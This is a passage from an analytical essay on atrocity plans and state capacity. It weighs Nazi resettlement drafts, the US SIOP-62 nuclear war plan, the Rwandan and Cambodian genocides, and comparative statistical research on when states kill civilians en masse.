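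An official drafting a plan for the regime had good reason to make it ambitious. A plan to remove 31 million people took some months of staff work and might bring the officials who wrote it a larger office and more power, while a modest plan could lose to a rival's. Hitler told his governors in annexed Poland only that he wanted their provinces to be completely German after ten years, and two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, competed to finish first. A regime that rewards officials in this way will produce more extreme plans than it carries out. Neal Ascherson's *Hopping in His Matchbox*, in the London Review of Books, adds that Hitler often watched a subordinate's policy take shape and then adopted it as his own "irrevocable decision".

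The same rewards encouraged officials to kill. Greiser recommended to Himmler the killing of 100,000 Jews in his province, which Kershaw describes as the start of the "final solution" there. In May 1942 he also recommended killing 35,000 Poles with incurable tuberculosis. Objectors said the second proposal would be hard to keep secret, would alarm the Poles and would help foreign propaganda. Greiser was still arguing for it in November, when he wrote that he saw no need to ask Hitler again. Both proposals went from the same governor to Himmler in the same year, so no one could have judged from their authorship alone which was more likely to succeed.

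How much a draft reveals also depends on how the dictator governs. Kershaw, who does not claim to be an expert on the Soviet Union, contrasts Hitler with Stalin, who chaired the important committees and sent many letters and directives. If this is right, a plan from Stalin's closest officials is more likely to have begun with his own instructions than one from Hitler's.

Kershaw thinks the regime could never have settled down and that its aims grew more extreme the longer it lasted, which makes a renewed attempt after victory more likely. But he also thinks it could not have outlived Hitler as a working system of government, which makes it doubtful that the SS would have had 30 years to finish.

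### Whether the planners drove the killing

Götz Aly and Susanne Heim attributed a much larger role in the Holocaust to the people who wrote such plans. Their 1991 book, later translated as *Architects of Annihilation*, argued that economists and population experts helped drive the murder. Noakes (2004) summarizes their argument in a review of the translation. The experts believed that Poland had too many unproductive peasants. They expected more efficient farming to put many peasants out of work, and thought that removing the Jews, who owned many small businesses in trade and crafts, would make room for these peasants in those occupations.

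Aly and Heim treated the Holocaust as one part of a wider "negative population policy" that also included the starvation of Soviet citizens and Generalplan Ost. They argued that the Germans killed the Jews first because this was the easiest part to carry out during the war. If they were right, the surviving drafts would be very good evidence of what would have come next, since the same planners had already seen one of their proposals become mass murder.

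Housden (1995), in *Population, Economics and Genocide*, describes how the historian Dan Diner accused Aly and Heim of taking official documents at face value. Diner thought the economic language was a bureaucratic rationalization of antisemitism. Aly answered that planners had combined economics and antisemitism from early on. In October 1939, for example, Theodor Schieder was working on a memorandum about a remaining Polish state with fewer people, more intensive farming and no Jews left. The memorandum is evidence of how planners thought, but it does not show that anyone with power acted on their reasoning.

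Noakes makes this gap his main objection. He accepts that the experts helped create a climate in which extermination seemed acceptable, but finds no proof that their arguments decided anything. In Aly's next book on the subject, the experts barely appear, and Himmler, Heydrich, Eichmann and Frank are the main figures. An exchange from November 1941 also counts against an economic motive. Hinrich Lohse, who governed the Baltic states, asked his superiors whether he should have Jews killed regardless of their economic usefulness. They replied that economic considerations were "fundamentally irrelevant".

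Housden compares the fates of Poles and Jews in the 38 volumes of Hans Frank's official diary. In March 1941 Frank announced that 4 to 5 million Germans would replace the 12 million Poles of the General Government within 15 to 20 years. He also expected all the Jews to disappear, so under his stated plans neither group would remain there.

In December 1942 Frank's state secretary, Josef Bühler, warned that 2 million Poles might soon receive no official food. A week later Frank said that some people wanted to exterminate all the Poles, and others wanted to kill those who were not working for Germany. The government adopted neither proposal. In 1943 Frank kept 200,000 tons of grain for his population instead of sending it to Germany, and decided to raise Polish workers' rations. The SS meanwhile murdered nearly all the surviving Jews in his territory.

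Housden concludes that the regime saw the Jews as an immediate threat and the Poles as a long-term burden. The comparison is valuable because both groups lived in the same territory, under the same governor and through the same food shortage. But Frank spared the Poles because he needed their labor during the war, and in August 1943 he was still saying that the land would become German after victory. His diary therefore shows that a plan to remove the Poles did not commit him to act at the first opportunity, though they might not have been safe later.

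### Murder without a blueprint

The lack of a draft is poor evidence that a population is safe. Historians generally agree that the Holocaust developed in stages and did not begin with a single order from Hitler, as a review of Browning's *The Origins of the Final Solution* explains. In 1939 the SS was still working on schemes to expel the Jews, and anyone reassured by the lack of a killing program would have been wrong.

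The murder of disabled people in Germany had very little formal basis either. Hitler refused to issue a law or decree. He signed a few lines on his private notepaper, and by mid-1941 his officials had killed more than 70,000 people.

Large operations do leave records once they start, which is why the missing papers of 1953 still count against the story of waiting trains.

### A plan with the means behind it

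The opposite mistake is to assume that a state will do what it has planned. Late in 1960 the US Defense Department approved the country's first comprehensive nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. According to *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004), a full preemptive strike would have sent more than 3,200 nuclear weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries.

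According to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, estimated in June 1961 that a full strike would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union, half its population, and 104 million in China. The smaller force that was always on alert would have caused about 80 million Soviet casualties.

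Other estimates were higher. The writer Fred Kaplan found an estimate of 285 million dead in navy papers. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, said the Joint Chiefs had reported 600 million to the White House (discussed in Burr 2023), but historians have not found that report. Planners mostly counted blast effects and left out mass fires, so their own figures were probably too low.

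These numbers are several times larger than any in the German plans. The United States also had the means ready, with bombers that could leave within 15 minutes to two hours, but no president ever carried out the plan.

A leader's approval of a plan does not prove that he wants to use it. President Eisenhower supported SIOP-62 but clearly disliked it. In 1958, after hearing a study in which the United States hit every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, he said there was a human limit to the devastation people could endure, and he asked for alternatives. He said the first report he received on SIOP-62 frightened him.

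The plan's size came partly from planning rules. The planners wanted to be 95 percent sure of destroying the targets that most threatened the United States, so they assigned several weapons to some of them. According to Burr, their rules called for three 80-kiloton weapons to destroy a city like Nagasaki, which a single 22-kiloton bomb had devastated. The army and navy thought this excessive but could not restrain the more powerful air force. Rivalry between offices can evidently enlarge a plan in a democracy too.

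### Conditional plans and wanted programs

SIOP-62 was a conditional plan. The United States would use it to retaliate for a Soviet attack or, as the National Security Archive explains, to strike first if intelligence showed that the Soviets were preparing one. Neither happened, so we can't tell whether a president would have carried it out. The case still shows that a state may have a plan, the means to carry it out and its leader's approval for years without starting the war in which it would use them.

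The German plans were conditional too, because most of them required victory in the East. But Hitler started a war to get that victory, while American presidents tried to avoid the war for which SIOP-62 was written. In 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara rejected air force proposals for a first-strike capability, partly because 100 Soviet missiles might survive the strike and kill about 50 million Americans. A government's efforts to bring about or prevent the condition for a plan are therefore good evidence of whether it wants the outcome.

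Another useful question is how the victims could have escaped. *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's September 1961 briefing for President Kennedy, presented the US nuclear war plan as an attack on "strategic targets". People in Soviet cities would have been in no danger from it if their government had kept the peace. Polish villagers, by contrast, could not have escaped Generalplan Ost by surrendering, because the planners meant to carry out most of it after a German victory.

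The distinction is sometimes blurred. As Burr notes, the commandant of the Marine Corps objected that SIOP-62 used one target list for the whole Communist bloc, so the United States would have attacked even countries that stayed out of the war. Millions of Chinese people could have died because of a Soviet decision. The plan's aims also went beyond destroying weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction China Soviet Union Viable Societies* (2018), a 1964 review included a retaliatory option to destroy the Soviet Union as a "viable" society. The Hunger Plan falls between the two types. Backe wanted the food and accepted the deaths as a consequence, but his government chose the invasion that put the plan into effect.

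### What makes a draft better evidence

Five features make it more likely that a regime would act on a draft:

1. A leader's order. An order to begin counts for more than approval of a text, because approval commits the leader to very little. Himmler's approval of Meyer's memorandum is still better evidence than a draft nobody in power had read.

2. Budget and staff. These should be judged against the size of the task. Meyer's research grants from 1941 to 1945 would have paid for about 85 years of work by researchers with doctorates. That was generous for writing plans, but trivial for removing millions of people.

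3. Trial runs. At Zamość the SS spent men and food it needed elsewhere, and real people lost their homes and lives. A military exercise is weaker evidence because it harms nobody and a state may hold it purely as a precaution.

4. Fit with the regime's stated ideology. This helps distinguish a program the regime wants from a precaution. But officials who are trying to please a leader will copy his ideas, so fit counts for more if he held the aim before he had power and flatterers.

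5. Persistence when costly. The SS went on murdering Jews when Germany needed workers and trains, whereas Frank put off plans against the Poles. This is often the best evidence, because an official who is only trying to please his superiors has good reason to stop once a plan begins to hurt them.

SIOP-62 had the president's support and an enormous budget and staff, which showed that the United States was prepared to carry it out if war came, but not that it wanted war. Testing a plan on real victims, or persisting with it despite heavy losses, is better evidence of what a regime wants.

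### A worked example

We can combine such evidence using Bayes' rule. We start with a prior, the probability we give a claim before seeing the new evidence. We then divide the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose 1,000 regimes have written atrocity plans, and 200 of them would carry out those plans if they had the means. Suppose also that leaders approve the plan in 80 percent of the regimes that would act and 20 percent of those that would not. That gives 160 approved plans in each group, so learning that a leader has approved the plan raises the probability that the regime would act from 20 to 50 percent.

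Now suppose that half of the 160 regimes that would act hold a trial run, compared with one in ten of the others. A trial run is then five times as likely if the regime would act. The 96 regimes that hold one include 80 that would act and 16 that would not, so 83 percent of them would act.

The calculation is shorter with odds. A prior of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by four and then by five gives odds of 5 to 1, which is again 83 percent. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were:

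| Assumption | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 20% | 1% | 17% | 40% | 93% |
| Approval 4 times as likely | Equally likely | 56% | 10 times | 93% |
| Trial run 5 times as likely | Equally likely | 50% | 10 times | 91% |

Changing the prior moves the result by 76 percentage points, about twice as much as changing either of the other inputs. This difference comes from the ranges in the table, since halving the odds at any step would have the same effect. The prior should have the widest range because it depends on which regimes we compare. Few of the states that have planned for nuclear war have ever used a nuclear weapon, while regimes that are already murdering civilians are much more likely to continue.

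A prior based on famous cases can also be too high. Historians often learn of a murderous regime's plans because it was defeated and its officials went on trial. A plan that nobody used may stay secret for decades. The Joint Chiefs' estimates of June 1961, for example, became public only around 2011.

The assumption about approval is weak for a regime like Hitler's. If officials could expect approval for almost anything radical, approval would be nearly as common for plans the regime would later drop as for plans it would carry out. In the table, that lowers the result to 56 percent, even with a trial run.

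The two pieces of evidence may also overlap, because a leader who approves a plan may order a trial run only to see whether it works. The figure of five must therefore come from comparing regimes whose leaders have already approved their plans. If a trial run were only twice as likely among those that would act as among those that would not, the result would be 67 percent.

For Germany in 1942, a prior of 20 percent is probably too low, because the regime was already murdering millions of people. But anyone who raises the prior for this reason can't also count those murders as evidence of persistence or ideological fit. The increase should be smaller for a plan against Poles than for one against Jews in another country, since Frank's government treated the two groups so differently.

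## How Cambodia and Rwanda killed on a large scale with little technology

Most of the German plans fell short even though Germany had railways, heavy industry and millions of soldiers. Cambodia and Rwanda were far poorer, but their rulers killed on an enormous scale. About a fifth of Cambodia's population died between 1975 and 1979 under the Khmer Rouge, a Communist movement that emptied the country's cities. Rwanda's government and its supporters killed most of the country's Tutsi minority in about 100 days in 1994, largely with machetes and clubs.

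These cases seem to count against premise 2, that atrocity plans stop because states lack the means. If a state can kill hundreds of thousands of people with farm tools, a lack of means may rarely save a population. But tools are only a small part of state capacity. A state also needs a way to get people in distant villages to obey.

### Counting Rwanda's dead

Rwanda had been in a civil war since 1990, when the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mostly Tutsi rebel army, invaded from Uganda. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana, a member of the Hutu majority. Hutu extremists took over the government and began killing Tutsi, along with Hutu who opposed them. The genocide ended when the RPF won the war and swore in a new government on 19 July.

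Researchers usually estimate the Tutsi death toll by subtracting the number of survivors from the number of Tutsi who lived in Rwanda before the genocide. Both numbers are disputed. The 1991 census counted 597,459 Tutsi, or 8.4 percent of Rwandan citizens, but this was probably an undercount. Some Tutsi registered as Hutu to escape discrimination, and the government may have wanted a low figure to justify small Tutsi quotas in schools and public jobs.

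McDoom (2020), in *Contested Counting*, used local registers instead. Officials in charge of blocks of ten households reported births, deaths and moves, and they knew their neighbors too well for a family to hide its ethnicity. In the 1983 registers, 10.8 percent of the population was Tutsi, which implies about 800,000 Tutsi in April 1994. Verpoorten (2020), in *How Many Died in Rwanda?*, got almost the same number from the 1987 registers. She assumed fewer survivors because the later counts may include people who returned from abroad or claimed to be survivors to get support.

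The table compares their results with three other estimates that McDoom discusses, which come from Human Rights Watch, the political scientists Christian Davenport and Allan Stam, and the Rwandan government. The shares are calculated by simple division.

| Estimate | Tutsi before the genocide | Survivors | Killed | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davenport and Stam | 506,000 | 130,000–300,000 | 206,000–376,000 | 41–74% |
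| Human Rights Watch | 657,000 | 150,000 | 507,000 | 77% |
| McDoom | 800,000 | 278,000–309,000 | 491,000–522,000 | 61–65% |
| Verpoorten | 812,000 | 150,000–250,000 | 562,000–662,000 | 69–82% |
| Rwandan government | 1.3 million (implied) | 309,000 | 1,006,000 | 76% |

The first and last rows are the least plausible. Davenport and Stam start from fewer Tutsi than even the census found. The government's figure would make the Tutsi 17.8 percent of the population, a slightly larger share than in colonial times, although many had fled around independence. A reasonable range is therefore about 490,000 to 660,000 dead, or 60 to 80 percent of Rwanda's Tutsi. This excludes the Hutu who died, including 25,000 to 45,000 people whom the RPF killed between April and August, according to a UN consultant's 1994 report.

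Over the 104 days from 6 April to 19 July, that range works out to an average of 4,700 to 6,400 Tutsi deaths a day. In Hungary, the SS and the gendarmes, who had trains and a death camp, deported nearly 8,000 people a day. The daily toll in Rwanda was much higher than the average at first, because most of the large massacres took place in April.

### From the capital to the cell

Rwanda was poor but densely governed. It had 11 prefectures, each under a prefect, and 145 communes, each under a burgomaster. Below them were about 1,500 sectors and 6,300 cells. A cell averaged about 1,200 inhabitants, and the heads of ten-household blocks reported to its leader.

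The Rwandan state knew who its Tutsi were, even those who had misreported their ethnicity in the census. In Gikongoro prefecture, the 1991 census counted 12.8 percent of the population as Tutsi, while local registers from 1990 listed 17.5 percent. Verpoorten explains that local officials could ask for identity cards, which stated the holder's ethnicity, but census takers were not allowed to.

Rwandan officials were also used to summoning people to work. Since the 1970s the government had required adults to do unpaid communal labor, known as *umuganda*, and local leaders kept track of who came. In 1994 organizers often called killing "work", and many of the same leaders summoned men to patrols and roadblocks. The habit of obeying such summonses probably made recruitment easier, though nobody can say how many men would have stayed home without it.

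*How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* (Straus 2004) describes four settings for the killing. The largest massacres took place in churches, schools and government buildings where Tutsi had gathered. Killers also stopped people at roadblocks, went from house to house, and searched fields, woods and marshes. A government study attributed 38 percent of the deaths to machetes, 17 percent to clubs and only 15 percent to firearms, but Straus warns that its accuracy cannot be verified.

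Rwanda's central government could not count on everyone to obey its orders. Straus found large regional differences in when the violence began and who controlled it. Butare had one of the largest Tutsi shares of any prefecture, and its prefect, a Tutsi, kept most of the area fairly calm for almost two weeks. The government then dismissed him, and on 19 April the interim president gave a speech there urging people to join the killing. Large massacres followed within days, and only about a quarter of Butare's Tutsi survived the genocide.

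The killing spread in Butare after the central government intervened, which is good evidence that the government drove the genocide. Butare also suggests that a single official could delay the killing until his superiors replaced him. Straus identifies Giti as the only commune under government control where no genocide took place.

### How many people took part

Estimates of the number of killers used to range from tens of thousands to three million, about the whole adult Hutu population. To get a better figure, Straus interviewed 210 prisoners in 15 prisons in 2002. All had pleaded guilty and been sentenced, so they had less reason to lie than people awaiting trial. He chose most of them at random because prison authorities often decide whom a visitor meets.

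He asked how many people had joined the prisoner's attack and how many cells they came from. The 166 men who could answer both questions described groups that averaged 22 people per cell. Only one person in the whole sample said he had attacked alone. Straus then worked out a national total in four steps:

1. Genocide took place in 133 communes with an average of 44 cells each, or 5,852 cells. At 22 people per cell, that gives 128,744 perpetrators.
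2. The 22 people took part in a single attack, but the groups changed over time. He raised the figure to 30 to 35 people per cell for the whole genocide.
3. He added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen, for a total of 185,560 to 214,820.
4. He lowered the figure for 11 communes that had few Tutsi or that the RPF captured early, which left 178,300 to 207,560.

He rounded this to between 175,000 and 210,000 people, which is 7 or 8 percent of Hutu adults aged 18 to 54, or 14 to 17 percent of the men.

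The second step is the weakest, because it raises the number of civilians by 36 to 59 percent based only on his judgment. He also had to assume that recruitment worked much the same way everywhere, but in his sample the average group size per cell ranged from 10 people in Gikongoro to 38 in Butare, though he had few interviews in each prefecture.

Later evidence supports the total. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* uses court verdicts to estimate that between 229,069 and 234,155 people were guilty of violent offenses, and another 618,000 to 654,000 only of property crimes such as looting. Some writers' much larger counts of participants may therefore include people who stole from Tutsi but did not attack them.

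### What the ratio says about mass participation

If 175,000 to 210,000 people killed 490,000 to 660,000 Tutsi, there were two to four victims for every perpetrator. That is a very large number of perpetrators for a genocide, which suggests that the government needed the help of ordinary men to kill so many people.

Some perpetrators killed far more people than the average, however. The prisoners in Straus's sample admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. As an illustration, he supposes that 180,000 ordinary perpetrators killed at this rate, while 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and especially zealous civilians committed the remaining killings. With 500,000 victims, the ordinary perpetrators would account for about 25 percent of the deaths and the other 20,000 people for about 75 percent, or nearly 19 each.

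Prisoners have a reason to admit to fewer killings than they committed. If the true average was 1.4 killings per person, the ordinary perpetrators killed about half the victims. Human Rights Watch cautions that no simple formula relates the number of killers to the number of victims, since one soldier with a grenade launcher might kill dozens of people, while a group with clubs might kill one person together.

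The economist Rogall argues that the killers could reach such a toll in 100 days only because so many civilians joined them. His view is compatible with Straus's calculation if the civilians mainly helped in ways other than killing. People who blocked roads, surrounded houses and searched the marshes enabled a much smaller number of armed men to kill. The government probably needed most of its helpers to find victims and keep them from escaping.

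Globocnik had too few police for this work at Zamość. At the Rwandan ratio, killing 31 million people would have taken roughly 8 to 13 million perpetrators, about as many as all the settlers in the RSHA's draft. The ratio overstates the number needed in one respect, because the same men could have killed repeatedly over a 30-year program, but the Germans would also have had far less local help.

### What radio added

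Rwanda's extremists had one modern means of persuasion, the radio station RTLM, which urged its listeners to attack Tutsi and sometimes named people to kill. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, tried to measure its effect by comparing villages that could receive the signal with similar villages nearby where hills blocked it. He did not compare listeners with non-listeners because people who already hated Tutsi were more likely to tune in. If the hills have no other connection with violence, any difference in violence between the two groups of villages should be due to the broadcasts.

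He measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted in each village. Villages with better reception had more perpetrators, and he attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 percent of the violence, to the station. Militia violence also rose in villages next to those with good reception, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

The 10 percent figure is more useful here than the 51,000. Together, they imply about half a million perpetrators, more than twice Straus's estimate, presumably because many of the people prosecuted were innocent or had played a smaller part. Prosecutions are also an imperfect measure of killing because they depend on survivors and neighbors who are willing to accuse someone. Militias may also have reached villages with good radio reception more easily, although the study tried to adjust for such differences.

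Another criticism is that the study cannot show whether the same broadcasts would have led anyone to kill in peacetime. Every village in the comparison was in a country at war whose government was organizing massacres, so the study can estimate only what the radio added in those conditions. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), which discusses an earlier draft of the study, refers to Straus's argument that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence.

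If the estimate is roughly right, about nine-tenths of the violence would have happened without RTLM. The station added to the violence, but the government had other ways of recruiting people.

### Counting Cambodia's dead

The Khmer Rouge captured Phnom Penh, Cambodia's capital, on 17 April 1975 and ruled until a Vietnamese invasion drove them out in January 1979. Cambodia had no reliable census between 1962 and 1998, so demographers have to reconstruct the population before and after Khmer Rouge rule.

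*The Demography of Genocide in Southeast Asia* (Kiernan 2003) estimates Cambodia's death toll between April 1975 and January 1979 at 1.67 to 1.87 million, or 21 to 24 percent of the population. It starts with a population of 7.89 million, which would have grown to 8.21 million by January 1979 with natural growth of only 1 percent a year. A later count implies that only about 6.36 million people were alive by then, leaving 1.85 million unaccounted for. Adding up separate estimates for Cambodia's ethnic and regional communities gives a toll of 1.67 million.

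The evidence supports a wider range than his. In *The boundaries of genocide*, Heuveline (2015) treated 47 quantities as uncertain, including birth rates, migration and the death rates of the surrounding years. He projected the population forward from 1962 and backward from 1998, and compared the results in 10,000 simulations. His middle estimate is 1.9 million excess deaths (deaths beyond those that would have happened anyway), or 21 percent of the people at risk, with a 95 percent interval of 1.2 to 2.8 million. He estimated that life expectancy at birth for boys fell to about eight years.

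Heuveline estimates that about 1.09 million of these people, or 57 percent, died violently, with an interval of 730,000 to 1.46 million. He infers this from the age and sex of the missing. Hunger and disease kill mostly small children and the old, whereas more than 80 percent of the people he classes as having died violently were male. He thinks he may have undercounted violent deaths among women. His earlier survey, *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises* (Heuveline 2001), reported that most analysts attributed between a third and a half of the excess deaths to executions.

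That leaves roughly 800,000 deaths from starvation, disease and exhaustion. These causes are hard to separate because people weakened by hunger and forced labor often die of infections.

Researchers who mapped about 20,000 burial pits put the number of execution victims at 1,110,829, which is close to Heuveline's figure. Kiernan rejects their number because nobody had exhumed all the pits or established how the people in them died. A survivor from Pursat province remembered graves dug for people who had died of hunger and disease. The match may therefore be a coincidence.

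The Khmer Rouge singled out some groups. Kiernan estimates that 90,000 of Cambodia's 250,000 Cham, a Muslim minority, died. That is 36 percent, about twice the rate among the ethnic Khmer majority. Even so, most of the dead were Khmer, whereas the people Germany starved were mainly captives and minorities.

### Empty towns and cooperatives

Around two million refugees had crowded into Phnom Penh during the civil war. The Khmer Rouge ordered everyone out within days of taking the city and emptied the other towns too. Food was running short, but Heuveline thinks the motive was probably political. The townspeople, whom the regime called "new people", had to walk to the countryside, where they did heavy farm work on small rations in areas with deadly strains of malaria. The old, the sick and young children died in especially large numbers.

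By 1976 food was scarce for the whole civilian population, because the Khmer Rouge fed their troops first and exported rice to pay for weapons. They had put the peasants into cooperatives, which took the harvest, assigned the work and handed out the food. In many places people had to eat in communal kitchens, and guards could punish anyone who gathered their own food.

Many people in Kyiv and Kharkiv had survived under German occupation by trading with the villages. The Khmer Rouge prevented such trade with very little equipment. They moved the townspeople to the villages, abolished money and markets, and took control of the rice where it grew. With a cadre in every cooperative, they could starve a rural majority, which the German army had been unable to do.

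How far the center directed all this is still disputed. *Closing Order* (You and Lemonde, 2010), the indictment by the investigating judges of a UN-backed tribunal, describes a single chain of command. The leadership around Pol Pot, known as the Centre, stood above large zones, which it divided into sectors, districts, subdistricts and cooperatives. A committee under a secretary ran each level from the zone to the subdistrict and reported upward.

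In 2018 the tribunal convicted two surviving leaders, Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan, of genocide and crimes against humanity. The ECCC's *Summary of Judgement in Case 002/02* (2018) covers the cooperatives, the security centers, the persecution of particular groups, and the leaders' part in a joint criminal enterprise (a shared criminal plan). An extract that the ICRC reproduces describes the prison S-21 as part of a nationwide network for finding and eliminating the party's enemies.

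Other historians, including Michael Vickery, have put more weight on local commanders and on the anger of poor peasants, partly because conditions differed so much from zone to zone. The existence of a formal chain of command doesn't settle this, since officials can change an order as they pass it down. The emptying of every town is strong evidence of central direction, because local resentment would hardly have produced the same result everywhere within weeks. The purges are also evidence of central direction, since the Centre plainly distrusted its own officials but was able to have thousands of them arrested and killed, including zone leaders.

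It is harder to judge how far the central leaders controlled the starvation. They set impossible targets for rice, and local officials who feared punishment had strong reason to deliver the rice and feed people less. The leaders may not have planned a particular number of deaths from hunger. But Kiernan cites two of the regime's own population figures from 1976, and the one for August is 400,000 lower than the one for March. If the leaders believed even part of that decline, they kept the policy in place knowing that people were dying in large numbers.

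### Does technology matter?

These cases can be read as evidence that a determined government needs little technology to kill on a large scale, so advanced AI would change little. Rwanda's killers mostly used tools that farmers already owned, and Cambodia's rulers deliberately destroyed much of the modern economy they had inherited. The governments' poverty did not protect their victims. On this view, we should worry much less about killers' equipment than about who wants to kill and whether anyone will stop them.

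This is convincing about weapons. Neither government was short of ways to kill people it had already caught, and the SS wasn't either.

The governments of Cambodia and Rwanda could both reach into every village. Mann calls this ability infrastructural power, and a poor state can have a lot of it. Rwandan officials knew which households in a group of ten were Tutsi, and Cambodian officials decided who ate. The SS had this kind of reach over Jews in Hungary but not over Polish peasants around Zamość. Local control explains the difference between these outcomes much better than technology does.

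The second reading is better, and under it a narrower version of premise 2 still holds. A lack of means can stop an atrocity, but the means that matter most are the ability to find people, hold them and control their food. AI would then matter to the extent that it gave a ruler these abilities where he lacks them, or let him do without the thousands of people who provided them in Rwanda.

The same cases also show what limited the killing once a state had that reach. Rwanda's government could kill Tutsi only inside its territory, and not in the communes that the RPF already held. The country's small size made escape difficult, but perhaps 20,000 Tutsi reached Zaire and Tanzania. If the RPF had taken another three months to win, many of the people still in hiding would probably have died, though the killing could not have continued at April's rate because most of the potential victims were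 already dead.

In Cambodia many more people remained within the regime's reach. Excess deaths averaged about 42,000 a month, so another year at that pace would have caused half a million more deaths. Both regimes fell to foreign armies or rebels rather than to exhaustion. Pol Pot's government had provoked a much stronger neighbor, and Rwanda's was losing a civil war while it used soldiers and militias against civilians.

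We can't estimate from two countries how often village-level control leads to mass killing. Many governments have had such control and used it to vaccinate children or collect taxes. We would need to compare them with Cambodia and Rwanda before treating that control as a cause.

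## What comparative research finds about state capacity and mass killing

Since the early 1980s, researchers have compared governments that killed large numbers of civilians with governments that did not. Their studies bear on whether capable states are more likely to begin mass killing and whether they kill more people once they have begun. These are separate questions, though people often merge them. The answers can differ because a few leaders can decide on mass killing regardless of their state's resources, but they need thousands of other people to carry it out.

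### Which states begin

*No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff 2003), a study the CIA commissioned for early warning, contains the best-known model of how such killing begins. Harff examined 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, a government or a rebel authority tried to destroy an ethnic, religious or political group. Harff calls the destruction of political groups "politicide".

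She found six conditions that made genocide or politicide more likely: a history of upheaval, an earlier genocide, an ideology that excluded some group, autocratic rule, a ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority, and little foreign trade. A country in crisis with none of these had a 3 percent chance of genocide or politicide. The chance was 9 percent if autocratic rule was the only risk factor and 90 percent if all six were present.

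None of the six factors in Harff's model measures state capacity. The closest measure she tested was infant mortality, which is usually high where public services are poor, and it made no difference to the risk of genocide. But every country in her sample was already in crisis, so her model could not detect whether capable states avoid genocide mainly by avoiding civil wars and collapses.

The model also produced many false alarms. It correctly classified 26 of the 35 genocides and politicides, but it flagged 25 crises that had not led to one, so about half of its warnings would have been wrong. Harff was fitting the model to past cases, which is easier than predicting new ones. *New Lessons Learned?* (Hazlett 2011) retested it with more than ten years of new data and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustments. After the adjustments, an earlier genocide and a minority elite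 no longer helped with prediction. Both had been among the weakest results in the original study.

The political scientist R. J. Rummel emphasized the type of regime. He collected figures for "democide", his word for all murder by governments, from 1900 to 1987, and concluded that the less anyone can restrain a government, the more it kills. In *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*, a survey of the statistical literature, Hoeffler (2016) reports that national income, energy use and education, all rough signs of what a state can do, had no significant effect in Rummel's models. Of Mann's two kinds of power, Rummel's result is about despotic power.

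Many historians think Rummel's death tolls are far too high, especially for the Soviet Union. His main result also depends on which killings he counted. Hoeffler describes a test in which Wayman and Tago ran the same model on Rummel's data and on Harff's list. Democracy and communism had significant effects only in Rummel's data. They think the results differ because Rummel included indiscriminate killing, while Harff counted only attempts to destroy particular groups.

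Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004), in *Draining the Sea*, looked for a military motive for mass killing in 147 wars between 1945 and 2000. They defined mass killing as more than 50,000 civilian deaths. Governments were more likely to commit it when they faced a strong guerrilla movement with wide civilian support. Guerrillas depend on local people for food, shelter and information, so a government that cannot defeat them directly may attack the people who supply them. Whether the government was democratic had only a small effect on the likelihood of mass killing.

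This is evidence against a simple link between greater means and more killing. A government that could find and defeat guerrillas would have less reason to destroy their villages.

### Studies that measure capacity directly

Earlier research found no consistent relationship between military strength and genocide. Colaresi and Carey (2008) suggest in *To Kill or to Protect* that this is because a government can use armed forces either to protect people or to kill them. They expected leaders who faced few constraints to be more likely to use their forces for genocide.

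*Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* (Chae, 2025) tests a similar idea using data on 60 governments and 195 rebel groups from 1990 to 2011. Each observation is one year of conflict between a government and a rebel group. Chae measures military capacity by combining the number of soldiers, total military spending and spending per soldier. A weak army may rob civilians for supplies, lose control of its men or fail to tell rebels from bystanders. A strong army has fewer of these problems, but it can do more damage if its leaders want to harm civilians.

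Chae found no clear relationship between military capacity and the killing of civilians across all governments, but the results differed by regime type. In the most autocratic states, raising capacity from the average to one standard deviation above it increased the chance that the government killed civilians by 28 percentage points, while in full democracies it reduced the chance by 9 points. Greater capacity also increased the chance by 16 points where the rebels represented an excluded ethnic group, and reduced it by 6 points where they did not.

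This result on onset is the most relevant to the argument about future rulers, because Himmler and his planners worked for a dictatorship and had targeted groups with no political voice. But Chae's data include any government that killed at least 25 civilians, far fewer than would have died under the plans considered here. A measure of state capacity based on soldiers and budgets also does not show whether officials know who lives in a village.

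Contrary to Harff, Uzonyi's *State failure, genocide and politicide reconsidered* (2023) finds that state failure has made genocide and politicide less likely since 1946. Leaders of a collapsing state may feel threatened enough to kill, but they have lost the officials who could find the victims and the officers who could direct the troops. Uzonyi points out that state failures such as those in Nicaragua in 1979 and Lesotho in 1998 did not lead to genocide.

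Mass killing can also cause a state to fail, so a simple comparison could make state failure look like a cause of killing when it is a result. Uzonyi therefore estimates two equations together, one for state failure and one for killing, and allows for unmeasured causes that affect both. This is reasonable, but it depends on assumptions about those unmeasured causes that nobody can fully check.

Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of "state failure". Harff includes civil wars and changes of regime, even when the government still functions, while Uzonyi means the collapse of central authority. Rwanda in 1994 was in crisis by Harff's definition, but its leaders could still summon men in most villages. Harff and Uzonyi could both be right if genocide is most likely when a government is badly threatened but still works.

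State capacity also changes too slowly to explain why killing starts in a particular year. Chesler and Verdeja (2025), in *Triggers of State-Led Mass Killing*, test seven possible triggers, including battlefield losses, protests and coups, in all countries from 1989 to 2017. All seven are events that might threaten a government, and none is an increase in state capacity.

### How many people they kill

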